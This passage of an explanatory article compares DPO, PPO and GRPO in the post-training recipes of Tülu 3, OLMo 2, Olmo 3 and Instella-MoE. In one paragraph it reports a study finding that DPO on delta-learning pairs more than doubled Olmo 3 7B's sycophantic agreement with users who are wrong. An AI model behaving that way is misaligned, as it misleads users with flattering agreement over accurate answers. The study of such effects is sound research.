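OLMo 2 has the same sequence of stages as Tülu 3, but its developers found that it needed much higher learning rates. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the best DPO rate among the five they tried was $2\times10^{-6}$, four times the rate for Tülu 3 8B.

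Olmo 3 is the best evidence that DPO can add something SFT cannot. Its preference data follow the delta learning approach of Geng and colleagues, who raised the Tülu 3 8B SFT model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4 using response pairs generated by two weak models. For Olmo 3, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score on every task tested, while DPO on the pairs brought strong gains. Both runs used the same chosen responses, so the gain must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

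This approach may also make models more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, after each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning stage. The DPO data contained 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the choice of data explains at least part of the increase.

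A recipe that works for one model can also fail on another for reasons unrelated to the loss. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When its developers first ran DPO on an Olmo 3 preference dataset, the model became less accurate than it had been after SFT. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) traces this to the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts, which the developers had set for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. With these mechanisms on, the top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's choice for 54% of tokens. Turning them off reduced that share to 5%, and DPO then made answers more helpful without harming reasoning.

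### How verifiable rewards and GRPO changed the choice

In 2023, developers were choosing between PPO and DPO to train a model on preferences. They can now use both DPO and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can also train a model with verifiable rewards on tasks such as maths, which requires no preference labels. Preferences cover qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which no program can check.

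A verifiable reward also replaces the reward model, one of the hardest parts of PPO to get right. In the Tülu 3 project, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned 0. Adding the reward model's score to this reward made the results noisier and lowered performance on GSM8K. The developers still trained a reward model, because PPO worked best when the value model started as a copy of it. Training the reward model took another 72 GPU-hours for the 8B model.

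GRPO removes that step too, so OLMo 2's developers no longer needed a reward model when they switched from PPO to GRPO for their 32B model. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose 2 of 8 responses to a problem are correct, and correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct responses have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 8 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

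DPO can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of their 7B model, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and DPO, filtering the training problems separately for each. The version with DPO had better overall results. The developers suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model solve problems on the first attempt that it previously solved only on some attempts, and that DPO provides a good starting point for this.

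The Tülu 3 experiments fit this result. Training reached the same reward on the GSM8K training problems whether it started from an SFT model or a DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually gave better results on test problems.

### What adoption says about quality

The number of developers using DPO is weak evidence that it produces better models. Ivison and Lambert co-wrote both the June 2024 study that found PPO ahead and the Tülu 3 report five months later. The Tülu 3 team chose DPO for preference training. In its own comparison, the two methods nearly tied, and DPO was cheaper.

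The recipes are also not independent evidence for DPO. The Allen Institute for AI led the work on Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and Instella-MoE reused Olmo 3's data. The SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 teams arrived at the same pairing of Qwen models separately, according to Lambert, which is better evidence that this kind of data works. But in both cases a stronger model supplied the chosen responses. Frontier developers have no stronger public model to generate those responses, so DPO might help them less.

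Much less is known about the leading closed models. Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena in November 2024 had released its post-training data. OpenAI described its use of PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, but that does not show what it uses now. Outsiders generally cannot tell which preference algorithm a closed model was trained with, how much computing power that stage took or whether the developer tested an alternative. Public accounts of these models do not mention DPO, but that is not evidence that their developers rejected it.

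In his 2026 lecture, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it suits recipes with data from many teacher models, and that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. He presents his account of DPO's current role as a set of hypotheses. His experience with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 gives his opinion some weight, but he cites no experiment that compares the methods at the frontier.

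Olmo 3's results show that DPO can be part of the best recipe a developer tests, at least for a 7B model and a fairly short reinforcement learning run. The experiment compared using DPO with skipping preference training, so it does not refute Lambert. PPO or GRPO with a good reward model might have prepared the model better.
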